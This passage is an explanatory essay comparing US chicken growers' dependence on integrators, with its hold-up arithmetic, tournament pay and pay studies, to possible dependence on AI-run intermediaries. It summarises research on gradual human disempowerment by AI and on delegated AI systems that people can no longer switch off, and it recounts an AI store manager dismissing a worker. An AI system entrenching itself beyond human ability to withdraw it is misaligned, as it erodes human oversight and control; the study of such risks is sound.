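# Dependence on AI-run intermediaries and gradual human disempowerment: the evidence from contract farming

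## What is the worry about depending on AI-run intermediaries?

In contract farming, a farmer and a buyer make an agreement before planting or before the young animals arrive. Most of the American corn, soybean and wheat harvest falls outside such agreements, according to *Farmers’ Use of Contracts Has Declined Over Last 25 Years* (Whitt, 2022). A corn farmer can store the harvest, watch the price and sell to whichever grain elevator, mill or ethanol plant pays best that month. The price may be poor, and in a bad year it may not cover costs, but a buyer who offers less than the others gets no corn.

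A farmer who raises chickens for meat starts by borrowing. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates that one chicken house costs at least $350,000, according to *USDA Delays Rule to Regulate Deceptive Payment Terms for Poultry Growers*. A standard farm has four houses, which brings the total to $1.4 million or more. A poultry company, called an integrator because it owns the chicks, the feed and the slaughter plant, delivers chicks and feed and collects the grown birds some weeks later. The company owns the birds throughout, while the farmer, or grower, supplies the houses, labour and utilities and is paid for each flock. Farmers raise 96.2 percent of American meat chickens this way, according to the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Poultry Grower Payment Systems and Capital Improvement Systems* (2025), a federal rule on growers' pay. The grower's loan usually runs much longer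 than the contract. Because feed and live birds are costly to move, the farm has to be close to the company's plants, usually within 50 miles, and many growers have only one or two companies in reach.

MacDonald (2014), in *Technology, Organization, and Financial Performance in U.S. Broiler Production*, found that growers' households reported higher incomes on average than other American households, including farm households, though with a wider spread. But growers have fewer options than corn farmers when they get a bad offer. A corn farmer can take the crop to another elevator, while a grower has four buildings that are useful for little except raising chickens, a bank loan to repay, and perhaps no other company to contract with.

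Companies have started to let AI systems make the kinds of decisions that an integrator makes about its growers: who gets work, what the work pays, and whether it was good enough. People who earn their living through such a company could end up in the same position as the growers. Some researchers on AI risk have described a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and states, and humans slowly and possibly irreversibly lose influence over them without any sudden takeover. The worry is that if enough people came to depend on AI-run organisations as growers depend on integrators, that might be one way this happens.

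### Two kinds of farm contract

Minot and Sawyer, in *Contract Farming in Developing Countries*, define contract farming as an agreement, made before planting, in which the farmer commits to produce a given product in a given way and the buyer commits to purchase it. The buyer often also guarantees a price and provides credit in the form of seed, fertiliser and advice. A trader who agrees to buy the harvest only after planting does not count, because the trader provides no inputs or credit and has no say in how the farmer farms.

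USDA's economists divide these agreements into marketing contracts and production contracts. Under a marketing contract, Whitt explains, the farmer owns the crop while it grows. The contract sets a price or pricing formula, the quantity and quality, and a delivery schedule, and the buyer has little to do with the growing. Crop farmers typically sign marketing contracts, for example with millers or ethanol plants. Under a production contract, the buyer usually owns the commodity while the farmer raises it. The buyer also provides the inputs and instructions and pays the farmer a fee. Hog and poultry farmers rely heavily on production contracts.

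Ownership of the goods matters a good deal in a dispute. A wheat farmer who falls out with a miller still has wheat to sell, but a chicken grower in a dispute with an integrator has nothing to sell because the integrator owns the birds.

Few farms work under either kind of contract, but those that do produce a lot. In 2020, 7 percent of US farms used contracts, down from 13 percent in 1996, but contracts covered nearly a third of the value of US farm production. Production contracts alone accounted for 2 percent of farms and 16 percent of the value. Minot and Sawyer's rough estimate for developing countries is that probably 1 to 5 percent of farm households in many of them are under contract. There are exceptions such as Benin, where about a third of farmers grow cotton, nearly all of it under contracts or government schemes.

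Small farmers in poor countries often lack information about new crops, money to invest in them and protection against a failed season, and a contract with a buyer can help with all three. Contracts also appeal to buyers, especially when they own a large plant that loses money if it stands idle, or when the product spoils quickly and varies in quality. Critics say large firms take advantage of poor farmers' land and labour, pay them less than the minimum wage and in effect take over their farms. Both accounts can be true of the same farm, since a farmer who gets needed credit from the buyer then owes the buyer money.

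### What counts as an AI-run intermediary

Whitt calls the companies that contract with farmers "intermediaries who coordinate production", and the word also suits AI-run organisations. An AI-run intermediary is an organisation or platform that stands between people and their customers, where AI decides who gets work, at what price, and whose work to accept. How much the AI decides varies, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

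In the weakest grade, software advises a human manager. It ranks job applicants or predicts which supplier will deliver late, but the manager decides and can ignore the advice. In the middle grade, software sets pay and access by itself under rules the company has set. For example, a delivery app might offer a job to one courier at one price and offer nothing to another courier nearby. People at the company can change the rules, but nobody reviews individual cases. In the strongest grade, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision) runs the business.

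A shop in San Francisco shows how blurred the grades are in practice. The startup Andon Labs put an AI agent named Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of a store called Andon Market. Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and dealings with vendors, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). In August 2026 it dismissed a worker, which *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after a staff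 member prompted it further. The store belongs to the strongest grade on paper, but the firing looks more like software giving advice while a person steers it towards a result.

Andon Labs also took care that nobody would depend on Luna in the way a grower depends on an integrator. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the two full-time workers Luna hired, and it guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and adding "For now." A supplier's position is a little more like the grower's, since Luna can simply stop ordering, but someone who makes candles or prints can sell to many other shops. How much an AI decides is separate from how much people depend on the business, and the worry requires both. A sole local buyer that uses AI only for advice could do a farmer more harm than a fully automated shop that is one of many possible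 buyers.

It also matters whom the intermediary represents. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI "market intermediaries" that would negotiate with service providers on behalf of large groups of consumers, pooling their buying power so that big suppliers could no longer deal with them one at a time. Similar intermediaries could perhaps represent growers or couriers. The paper leaves open how scattered consumers would get good terms from the large AI providers themselves.

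### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the larger fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, but that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees this. People keep the economy directed towards human wants in two ways. They influence it deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because production needs their labour and thought, so firms have to pay them, and they spend the money on what they want.

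According to the paper, payment for labour in the United States has stayed around 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. In the paper's example of a cup of coffee, farmers, logistics workers and baristas each do their part mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can pay because they also do something that others will pay for.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over the rest as well. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers, and household spending would shrink unless governments redistributed on an unprecedented scale. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use AI instead. AI would also make more of the decisions that people make now, including whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier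 to use. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so competition pushes it to reduce that oversight. Once people expect a skill to be worthless in ten years, they stop learning it, which speeds up the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, adds an intermediate stage in which workers compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone.

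The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through share ownership, welfare payments or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Labour's share of output falls towards zero. Measured growth is high, but more and more of it serves purposes unrelated to human needs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains that keep people alive might lapse because other activities are more profitable.

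The authors cite rentier states, countries whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue, as a precedent for the general mechanism. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them. The parallel is suggestive, but it concerns governments, and even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army.

One hopeful reply is that people will stay necessary. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson for the view that people keep their bargaining power, in politics as well as at work, while they "remain indispensable for value creation". The paper examines this hope using bargaining theory and concludes that mutualism between humans and AI is unstable when their capabilities are unequal. Even without AI, people can be indispensable as a group while each person is replaceable.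 A chicken company needs growers, but it may easily do without any one of them. Contract farming therefore lets us examine how much the continued need for human work has protected individual farmers.

### The argument in five claims

To get from farm contracts to a loss of human control, one has to accept five claims:

1. Reliance on one intermediary weakens a person's outside option, which is the best that person could get by dealing with someone else or leaving the trade.
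2. The intermediary uses this weakness to worsen the terms.
3. The people concerned cannot easily leave or organise.
4. AI makes each of these effects stronger.
5. Across a whole society, the effects add up to a lasting loss of human influence.

Evidence from farming bears directly on only the first three, and none of them is inevitable. A farmer who puts one field under contract and keeps the others for the open market still has other sales to rely on. A buyer that could squeeze its suppliers may choose not to, because it wants willing suppliers next season. Economists call it hold-up when a buyer squeezes suppliers who have already sunk money into the relationship. Where farmers can easily leave, a buyer that treats them badly soon runs short of produce.

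The claim that AI strengthens these effects needs evidence from places where software already manages people. Decades of farm records come from companies run by people, so they can at most suggest where to look for it.

Extending the argument from chicken growers to a whole society is its largest leap, and a reader could accept everything before it and still reject this part. Chicken growers are a small group in a country that runs on everyone else's labour, and whatever they have lost to the integrators, they can still vote, sue and petition. In January 2025 USDA issued its rule to stop companies from cutting a grower's pay rate for ranking below other growers. The department has since postponed the rule's effective date to 31 December 2027 (Federal Register, 2026), so political remedies are slow but still available. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such remedies would weaken along with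 people's economic position, and no study of farmers can show what that would be like.

To judge whether such a loss would last, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking whether people could take a delegated task back in practice, whatever their formal rights. An organisation may keep full legal authority over an AI system and still be unable to switch it off because it has no workable way of doing without it. The paper does not regard this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and a tested handover procedure would all make it easier to stop using the system.

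## How does dependence on one buyer weaken a seller?

A farmer who has not yet built a chicken house can plant soybeans or take a job in town, so an integrator has to offer more than the farmer would earn from either. Once the house is built, the integrator only has to offer more than the farmer would get by abandoning it, which may be very little. The theory of hold-up explains how a freely chosen investment weakens the seller's bargaining position, and why this can also hurt the buyer. Economists developed the theory mainly to explain why firms buy their suppliers, so most of the standard examples come from industry.

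### From many bidders to one

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a hypothetical printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. If the printer moved the press elsewhere, it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs.

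Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that the newspaper business is bad and offer less. The printer would lose money at $4,000 a day but would lose more by refusing, because the press has to be paid for either way. The publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the printer. Without the second publisher, the first could push the price down to about $2,500, where the printer would do just as well by moving the press. The paper's term for the money at risk is "appropriable quasi-rent", which is income the printer needed to buy the press but does not need to keep it running where it is.

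The printer can use a similar tactic against the newspaper. A newspaper cannot delay an edition for long, so the printer can invent a breakdown or threaten to remove the press. Removing it might be illegal, but losing the press would hurt the newspaper long before a court ruled.

*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson, 1979) describes how a competitive market can narrow to one buyer and one seller. Many suppliers may compete for the order at the start, but the winner then buys special equipment or trains its workers for this one customer. The supplier is then "locked into" the deal, and the customer can no longer get the same item elsewhere on good terms.

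A complete contract would solve the problem, but nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen over ten years or describe it in words a court could apply. Williamson says that a general promise to behave responsibly would be enough if people always kept it, but that courts cannot enforce one.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, turned this into a formal model with two dates. At the first date, the parties sign a contract that leaves important decisions open, and each then makes investments that the contract cannot specify. At the second, they learn what needs doing and renegotiate. Renegotiation costs nothing in the model and neither side hides anything, so they always agree on the most productive course. All the waste arises at the first date, because each side knows it will have to share the returns on its investment,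 and this distorts how much it invests. Klein and colleagues expect people to hold back from specialised investments for the same reason, and to spend money on standby equipment and larger stocks that they would otherwise not need.

Some farmers seem to plan for this risk. A tenant who grows vegetables can leave after the harvest if the rent rises, but a tenant who has planted peach trees would have to leave the trees behind. In California in 1974, according to Klein and colleagues, the operators of 25 percent of vegetable and melon farms owned all their land, compared with 82 percent for fruit and nut farms. Researchers had run more than 800 tests of this family of theories by 2006, and Williamson (2009) reported in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that the results broadly supported it. But the theory mostly predicts which transactions firms will bring in-house, so such tests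 show that firms organise themselves as if hold-up were a danger. They provide much less evidence about how often a buyer actually squeezes a supplier, or how hard.

### A chicken house in numbers

To work out who gets what after renegotiation, Grossman and Hart use a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it would end up with if the talks failed, plus half of whatever is left. Suppose the deal is worth V in total, the seller's disagreement payoff is s and the buyer's is b. Then:

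Seller receives s + ½(V − s − b)

Buyer receives b + ½(V − s − b)

Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. When they are dividing money and each side values every unit equally, they share those gains equally.

In an invented example, a chicken house costs 100 to build and production in it yields 160 after all other costs, so building it creates 60 of new value. Only one integrator is in reach. If the talks fail, the grower can salvage 20 from the house and the integrator gets nothing. The grower has already spent the 100 by the time they bargain, so they are dividing the full 160. If they split the gain from a deal equally, the grower receives 20 + ½(160 − 20) = 90 and loses 10 on the house. A grower who foresees this does not build, and the integrator misses out on the 70 it would have made. The integrator would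 therefore be better off if it could commit to better terms before the grower builds. One way is to pay 10 of the building cost up front, which lets the grower break even and still leaves the integrator with 60.

If a rival integrator offers 100 for production from the same house, the grower's disagreement payoff rises from 20 to 100. That leaves 60 to divide, and the grower receives 100 + 30 = 130. The rival's offer raises the grower's payoff by 40, even though the grower still works for the first integrator.

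Finally, suppose the contract says that a grower who leaves must pay the first integrator 30. If the talks fail, the grower gets 100 from the rival and keeps 70 after paying the penalty, while the integrator gets 30. There is still 60 to divide. The grower receives half of that, for a total of 70 + 30 = 100, and just recovers the cost of the house. The clause moves 30 from the grower to the integrator even though the grower stays and never pays the penalty, so a search of the accounts for penalty payments would miss its effect. At least one American chicken company has written penalties for leaving into its contracts.

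A cost of leaving reduces the grower's payoff by half as much if the integrator doesn't collect it. If the grower had to spend 30 to refit the house for the rival, the grower's disagreement payoff would again be 70, but the integrator's would be zero, and the grower would receive 70 + 45 = 115.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements to an existing house. Suppose better fans cost 8 and add 10 to the value of production, but nothing to what the grower could get elsewhere. The grower would receive only 5 of the 10 and so would not buy them. In Grossman and Hart's model, each side, when deciding how much to invest, gives half the weight to what it would get if talks failed, even though they never fail in the model. Under their assumptions, the side that controls the assets may invest too much, because control improves its position if there is no agreement, while the other side invests too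 little.

This leaves the question of why real growers did build. The integrator may have compensated them in advance, or they may have trusted it and been right to. They may also have misjudged it, or circumstances may have changed in a way neither side expected. Klein and colleagues use the term opportunism only for breaches that the victim did not anticipate. A low payment to a grower with a large loan is therefore not enough to prove hold-up. One also has to know what the grower had good reason to expect when taking out the loan.

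### When does an outside option help?

With an equal split, any improvement in the grower's alternatives helps. If the salvage value rose from 20 to 30, the grower with one buyer would get 5 more. The main qualification from bargaining theory is that in some models where the two sides take turns making offers, an outside option matters only if it beats the deal on offer. A grower who can get 80 by staying cannot credibly threaten to leave for 20.

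In these models, the split depends on what each side receives during a standoff and how long it can wait. If both receive nothing during the standoff and are equally patient, they split the 160 evenly and the grower receives 80, whatever the salvage value is. A grower with loan payments due is probably less patient than a large company, and would then receive less than 80. A rival's offer of 100 would raise the grower's payment, but only to 100, because the integrator only has to match it.

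A buyer may also set the terms without haggling. In *Rich Consumers and Poor Producers*, Swinnen and Vandeplas (2009) model contract farming in developing countries in which the farmer can only accept or reject the buyer's offer, and so receives no more than the best alternative would provide. They note that some economists think this describes large firms and small suppliers better than an equal split of the gains does.

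| Grower's situation | Equal split | Outside option matters only if better | Take it or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, salvage value 20 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Rival offers 100 | 130 | 100 | 100 |
| Rival offers 100, penalty of 30 for leaving | 100 | 80 | 70 |

A rival helps the grower under all three rules, and the penalty takes away some or all of that help. The rules differ in how much the grower gains when a poor alternative improves. Raising the salvage value from 20 to 70 would give the grower 25 more with an equal split, 50 more with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and nothing more under the rule in the middle column. Someone who wants to help dependent sellers by giving them a slightly better fallback therefore needs to know how the parties bargain, and in particular whether the fallback is good enough that a seller would use it.

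### Monopsony

A buyer can also have power over sellers who have invested nothing. This happens in a monopsony, a market with a single buyer or one where a buyer can lower its price without losing all its sellers.

Suppose a cannery is the only tomato buyer in a valley where the land would grow beans just as well. It can get 10 tonnes of tomatoes by paying 100 a tonne, but to get 11 it has to pay 105, because the extra tonne comes from a farmer who would do better with beans at the lower price. If it pays everyone the same price, the eleventh tonne costs it 155, which is 105 for that tonne and another 5 on each of the first ten. The cannery will turn that tonne down even if it is worth 150 to the business and a farmer would grow it for 105. It therefore buys less than competing canneries would and pays a lower price, even though any farmer who dislikes the price can plant beans next spring.

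Hold-up, by contrast, can occur in a market that is open to everyone. Ten integrators might compete for a new grower, and the winner could still worsen the terms after the grower had built houses to its specifications. Klein and colleagues note that a monopolist's extra income depends on keeping competitors out, while a quasi-rent requires only an asset that is costly to move or adapt. They add that such an investment can create monopsony power over whoever made it, so the two problems often go together.

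The USDA Economic Research Service's *The Viability of Spot-Market Transactions in the Poultry, Egg, and Pork Industries* points out that a chicken house, even if it is useless for anything except chickens, ties its owner to one company only if there are also few buyers. Many growers came to have few buyers as processors gathered their farms closely around large plants. Growers are also under time pressure because birds have to reach the plant within a narrow range of ages. Minot and Sawyer observe that farmers with perishable crops lose much of their bargaining power at harvest unless a contract or a personal relationship assures them of a fair price.

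Comparing new and established sellers is a rough way to tell the problems apart. Poor terms for everybody from the start suggest monopsony. If newcomers get good terms and established sellers with houses and debts get worse ones, hold-up is more likely, though newcomers might also get better terms because their buildings are better.

### What restrains a buyer

A buyer's need for willing suppliers next season restrains it more when their trust is worth more to it. According to Klein and colleagues, a firm keeps its word as long as the future profit from being trusted, discounted to the present, exceeds what it could gain by cheating once. Suppose an integrator could take 40 from a grower now, and the grower's trust is worth 10 a year to it. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 10 a year for ever is worth 100 today, so the integrator keeps its word. If it plans to close the plant in three years,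 the same trust is worth only about 25, so it gains more by taking the 40.

The paper also describes how this restraint can fail. In the last year of a relationship there is no future business to lose, so the firm cheats. If the other side expects that, it has no reason to trust the firm the year before either, and so on back to the beginning. A firm with a good name that it can sell or use with other partners has a reason to behave even at the end. An expanding firm also has more future business to lose, so an integrator recruiting growers for a new plant has a stronger motive to treat them well than one that already has all the houses it needs. But reputation restrains a company only when people who can still refuse to sign hear about the mistreatment, so it protects growers who have already built only while the company is looking for others.

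Long contracts protect sellers best when the terms are simple. Klein and colleagues note that people build, and sometimes plant orchards, on rented land because a lease is easy to describe and the landlord cannot take the land away during a lawsuit. They expect more trouble when the landlord also controls the irrigation. A chicken grower is more like a tenant who depends on the landlord for water, because the integrator supplies the chicks and the feed.

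A contract clause that protects one side may also expose the other. In 1919 the carmaker General Motors promised to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, which made it safe for Fisher to invest in special machinery. The price was cost plus 17.6 percent, and when demand for closed cars soared, General Motors came to believe it was paying too much. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher also refused to build its plants next to the carmaker's, and General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase later sharply disputed this history, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

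A buyer with an expensive plant to keep busy also depends on its suppliers, but Minot and Sawyer think this is usually less of a problem for buyers because they have many farmers to choose from. The chicken house example shows how much a grower loses by being replaceable. Suppose again that there is no rival, but that the integrator could make 60 by giving the flock to another grower with an empty house. The integrator's disagreement payoff rises from nothing to 60, and the grower's share falls from 90 to 20 + 40 = 60.

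Farmers gain some power when they can break the contract. In Swinnen and Vandeplas' model, the buyer supplies seed and fertiliser on credit. A farmer can sell these instead of using them, or sell the finished crop to somebody else, though doing so damages the farmer's reputation. When courts are too weak to prevent this, the buyer has to pay enough to make keeping the contract worthwhile, which can sometimes raise the farmer's income. If the necessary premium is too high, the buyer offers no contract.

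The buyer's employees may also act as a check on the buyer. Williamson suggests that a buyer's staff and a supplier's staff who deal with each other for years come to trust each other's integrity, and that some will refuse to use a contract's wording to defeat its purpose.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that treats them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A grower might use voice to dispute the weight of a flock or ask for healthier chicks.

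Hirschman thought that voice becomes more important when people cannot leave, but also that complaints carry more weight when backed by a threat to leave. In the equal-split example, leaving takes a grower with a rival's offer from 130 to 100, a loss of 30, and a grower without one from 90 to 20, a loss of 70. The grower with the offer can therefore credibly threaten to leave over a much smaller grievance, and has less to fear if the integrator responds to a complaint by ending the contract. A grower with no alternative has to consider whether arguing about one flock is worth risking the farm, and may well keep quiet, which an observer could easily mistake for contentment.

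Exit does not always strengthen voice. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks, and the railways could rely on public money to make up for the lost business. Similarly, when a few sellers leave easily, a buyer may lose its most troublesome critics without being hurt.

People who cannot leave individually can sometimes regain a say by acting together. Klein and colleagues see this as one reason for unions where workers' skills are useful to only one firm. A union can strike if the firm breaks a promise, and it outlasts any one worker's career, so the firm cannot safely cheat workers who are about to retire. The same reasoning would apply to growers. An integrator with a spare house can replace one grower who complains, but it would struggle to replace all of them before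 the next flock.

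## What happened to American chicken growers?

An integrator that wants a new grower first tells the farmer what to build. Koch Foods, the fifth-largest chicken company in the United States, asks for houses 66 feet wide and 600 feet long. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2023), which opened a case against Koch over the penalties it charged growers for leaving. Its claims about Koch are allegations, and the two sides settled, so no court tested the evidence at trial. But the *Complaint* describes the process of starting a chicken farm, from the first plans to the first payment, in unusual detail.

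### From the plans to the first flock

Along with the plans, Koch gives the farmer a simple forecast of pay before loan payments and running costs. It also tells a local bank that it will send birds once the houses are ready. The bank studies Koch's standard contract, often before the farmer has seen it, and decides whether to lend. One house costs about $500,000, and a farm needs two to four to supply a company like Koch. Most farmers borrow at least 90 percent of the cost, usually for 10 or 15 years.

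The farmer signs the contract only after building the chicken houses. By then a farmer with two houses owes about $900,000 and can hardly reject the contract over one clause. The bank also generally lends on condition that the farmer accepts Koch's terms unchanged, and Koch doesn't negotiate over pay.

Koch rarely commits to a grower for more than five years. Across the industry, many contracts cover a single flock, according to MacDonald and Key in *Market Power in Poultry Production Contracting*, and in 2006 only 13.9 percent of growers had a contract of five years or longer. Companies also rarely promise a number of birds. Koch's forecast assumes six or seven flocks a year, and a grower with a loan generally needs at least six to keep up the payments, but Koch decides how many to send. It deducts the loan payment from the grower's pay and sends it to the bank. It also forbids its growers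 to look after a competitor's birds, even on land they don't use for Koch.

### Tournament pay

Most farmers are paid for the quantity and quality of what they produce, but a chicken grower's pay also depends on how well neighbouring growers do. MPR News' *Chicken industry pits farmer against farmer* describes how this worked for Craig Watts, who raised birds for Perdue Farms in North Carolina. Perdue set an average price of 5 cents per pound of chicken. It then ranked the growers, mainly by how much weight their birds had gained for the feed they ate, and paid those at the top more and those at the bottom less, a system economists call a tournament.

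The top grower can earn up to 50 percent more per pound than the bottom one. Watts had 30,000 chicks in a house and raised them to about 4.5 pounds, so if they all lived, a flock would weigh about 135,000 pounds. At 5 cents a pound, that comes to $6,750. If the bottom grower got 4 cents a pound and the top grower got 6, they would earn $5,400 and $8,100 for flocks of that weight.

Tomislav Vukina, an economist at North Carolina State University, calls the tournament system "really brilliant". A company can't watch hundreds of farmers at work, but it can compare their results, and a heatwave that slows every flock in the district leaves the ranking largely unchanged. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, defends the system on similar grounds. In NCC Washington Report's *Trump Administration Delays Biden Era Poultry Payment Rule, NCC Urges Full Recission* (2026), the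 council argued that a federal rule on tournament pay, since postponed, would make companies pay every grower the same rate regardless of how hard they worked or how good their chicken houses were.

The tournament therefore partly rewards borrowing. MacDonald and Key found that growers whose houses had tunnel ventilation, which controls the temperature better, earned about 8 percent more per pound than growers without it. A grower who installs it moves up the ranking and pushes somebody else down. If every grower installs it, the company spends less on feed, but the growers end up roughly where they started, with larger loans, unless the company raises the average price.

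Watts thought instead that his rank depended mostly on which chicks the company sent him. He had finished at the top, at the bottom and everywhere in between, although, as he put it, "I'm the same guy doing the same thing". In *Three Essays on The Problem of Hold-up in Broiler Industry*, Leegomonchai (2003) used records from five contracts to test whether companies steered better or worse chicks and feed to their stronger growers. There were occasional signs of unequal treatment but no consistent pattern. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't resolve Watts's complaint, because a grower who gets a bad batch of chicks by chance can still miss a loan payment.

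### Did growers with fewer buyers build less?

If growers fear hold-up, they should build less where fewer companies offer contracts. Vukina and Leegomonchai tested this in *Oligopsony Power, Asset Specificity, and Hold-Up* (2006), using a survey of growers in ten states. On average, growers reported 2.48 companies offering contracts in their area, and 28 percent reported only one.

Growers with fewer companies nearby had started with fewer houses, according to MacDonald and Key's summary of the results. *The Hold-up Problem in China's Broiler Industry* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) puts the gap between a one-company area and a competitive one at 0.54 houses, or almost 20 percent of the size of the average starting farm. Growers with only one or two companies in reach also made fewer major upgrades to their houses. Where there was only one company, the upgrades were less likely to improve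 growers' cash flow.

Vukina and Leegomonchai describe this as "moderate empirical support" for hold-up, which seems about right. Building fewer houses is a precaution, so it suggests that farmers saw the risk of hold-up but doesn't show that it happened to them. The cash flow finding comes closer to showing that, since these growers spent money on improvements and got less back, though Vukina and Leegomonchai call that part of their work an indirect test.

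Leegomonchai's dissertation, which Vukina supervised, had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier. It also used a 1999 survey of 1,010 growers in ten states, and found no significant link between the number of companies and how much growers invested. Leegomonchai concluded that growers needed no further regulation to protect them.

The dissertation, though, compared the number of houses growers had added since starting with the change in the number of companies around them, whereas the later result concerns how many houses they built at the outset, when they could still choose another trade. The dissertation's estimate was also extremely imprecise. For each additional company in the area, growers had added about half a house fewer, the reverse of what the theory predicts, but the margin of error was roughly six houses in either direction, and the average grower owned 3.5. A test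 this imprecise would have missed the difference that the 2006 article reported, so it is weak evidence that growers had nothing to fear.

Leegomonchai also found no significant link between the number of companies and the number of upgrades per house, and this estimate was much more precise. But upgrades are hard to interpret. A grower may install new fans to climb the ranking, or because the company has made them a condition of renewing the contract. With only one company in reach, growers might make fewer upgrades by choice and more under pressure, and the two effects could cancel out.

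Tang and colleagues studied the question in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, using a 2015 survey of 355 growers. Each additional company within 57 kilometres was associated with about 123,000 yuan more investment in chicken houses, or 5.65 percent of the average. The increase was about nine times as large for one of the two largest companies as for a smaller one. The number of companies made no detectable difference to spending on fans and spraying equipment, which a farmer can easily resell. This fits the theory well, but only 178 growers had recorded their equipment, and a smaller sample makes any link harder to detect.

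But every grower in the sample had at least five companies within that distance, and the average was nearly 15. Five would be unusually many for an American grower. Tang and colleagues estimate that going from 15 companies to one would cut investment by 78 percent, but they had no growers with only one company nearby to test this. Companies may also have set up where farms were already large, which would produce the same pattern without any fear of hold-up. The link remained when the researchers used statistical methods to try to rule this out, but they acknowledge that good methods for this are hard to find here.

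Longer contracts made no clear difference to investment in Jiangsu. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because the contracts don't guarantee a minimum number of flocks. A ten-year agreement is little help to a grower with a loan if the company can leave the chicken house empty for half of each year. Money paid in advance may increase investment more. Each yuan that a company contributed to building costs was associated with almost six yuan of extra investment, though the evidence for that figure is weaker.

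### Did they earn less?

MacDonald and Key looked at pay directly, which is a better test of whether companies take advantage of growers who have no other company to grow for. They used a USDA survey of chicken farms in 17 states that covered production in 2006. Three-quarters of the farms in the sample responded, and 1,387 growers gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. Growers reported how many chicken companies operated in their area, how many pounds of birds they had been paid for, and how much they had received.

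| Companies in the area | Share of growers | Average pay per pound | Yearly pay compared with similar growers who had four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.5% | 4.82 cents | 7% lower |
| Two | 28.7% | 5.05 cents | 4% lower |
| Three | 21.7% | 5.03 cents | 4% lower |
| Four or more | 25.1% | 5.14 cents | – |

The last column adjusts for bird size, the age and equipment of the houses, contract terms, the state and nonfarm earnings in the county. MacDonald and Key measured pay in several ways, and the gap between growers with one company and growers with four or more was about 7 to 8 percent each time.

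The average grower received $133,914 in fees that year, so 7 percent is about $9,400. MacDonald and Key call the effect small but economically meaningful, and point out that a modest difference in revenue can make a large difference to what a farmer keeps. For example, according to MPR News, a recruiting brochure from another company, Sanderson Farms, promised $222,856 a year from four houses, which would leave $60,000 after loan payments and the other costs it listed. A 7 percent cut would be about $15,600 a year. The loan payments would stay the same, so the cut would reduce the $60,000 by about a quarter.

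A grower's rank can matter more to their income than the number of companies nearby. A grower paid 10 percent below the average price loses more than a grower with one company nearby instead of four. But good and bad flocks may even out over the years, while the number of companies usually stays the same.

The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it compared different places at one moment, so it can't show that having fewer companies caused the lower pay. A district that is hard to supply with feed might attract only one company and also be worth less to that company, which would then pay less even if it had rivals. MacDonald and Key didn't know how far each farm was from the plant, so they used the number of growers and birds in the county as a rough substitute, and still found lower pay where there were fewer companies. But everything they measured explained only 18 percent of the variation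 in pay per pound, so something they didn't measure could still account for the link. Stronger evidence would come from following the same growers through a merger, or through the arrival of a second company, to see whether their pay changed.

The survey can't distinguish hold-up from monopsony either. Growers with older houses earned less, as expected if companies squeezed people who had built long ago, but older houses also waste feed, which could also explain the lower earnings.

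The survey did not include growers who had already gone out of business. If the worst-paid growers in one-company areas were the most likely to fail, the true gap would be larger than 7 percent.

### Koch Foods and the price of leaving

The number of companies in an area is a good measure of a grower's options only if the grower can switch between them. According to the Department of Justice, over 80 percent of Koch's growers were within reach of at least two competitors, and more than half were within reach of three or more. MacDonald and Key's method would put the growers with three or more in the best-paid category. But the Department alleges that from 2014 Koch used its contracts to make leaving too expensive.

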